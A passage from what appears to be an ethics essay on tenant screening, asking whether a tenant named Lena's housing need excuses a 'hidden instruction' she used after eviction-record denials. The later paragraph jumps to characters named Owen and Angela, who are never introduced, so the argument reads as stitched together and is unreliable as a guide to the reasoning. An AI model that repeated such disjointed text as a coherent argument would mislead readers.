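That advice is not much use to Lena if every landlord in town automatically refuses anyone with an eviction record. NCLC's *FCRA Remedies When Criminal Records Lead to Rental Denials* names about ten major screening companies, so one record can follow a tenant from landlord to landlord. If every landlord refuses her, Lena has a serious complaint against them and against a government that leaves her with nowhere to live. Her need may also excuse a hidden instruction without justifying it, meaning that we should blame her less even if she wronged the family behind her.

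A person's need supports a claim to a home they can keep. If Lena's income could not cover the rent, the instruction would get her a few months of shelter and then probably a second eviction. If Owen wants his loan to pay off rent arrears, his need may be as urgent as Angela's, but he could lose the flat anyway and still owe the lender if he can't make the payments.
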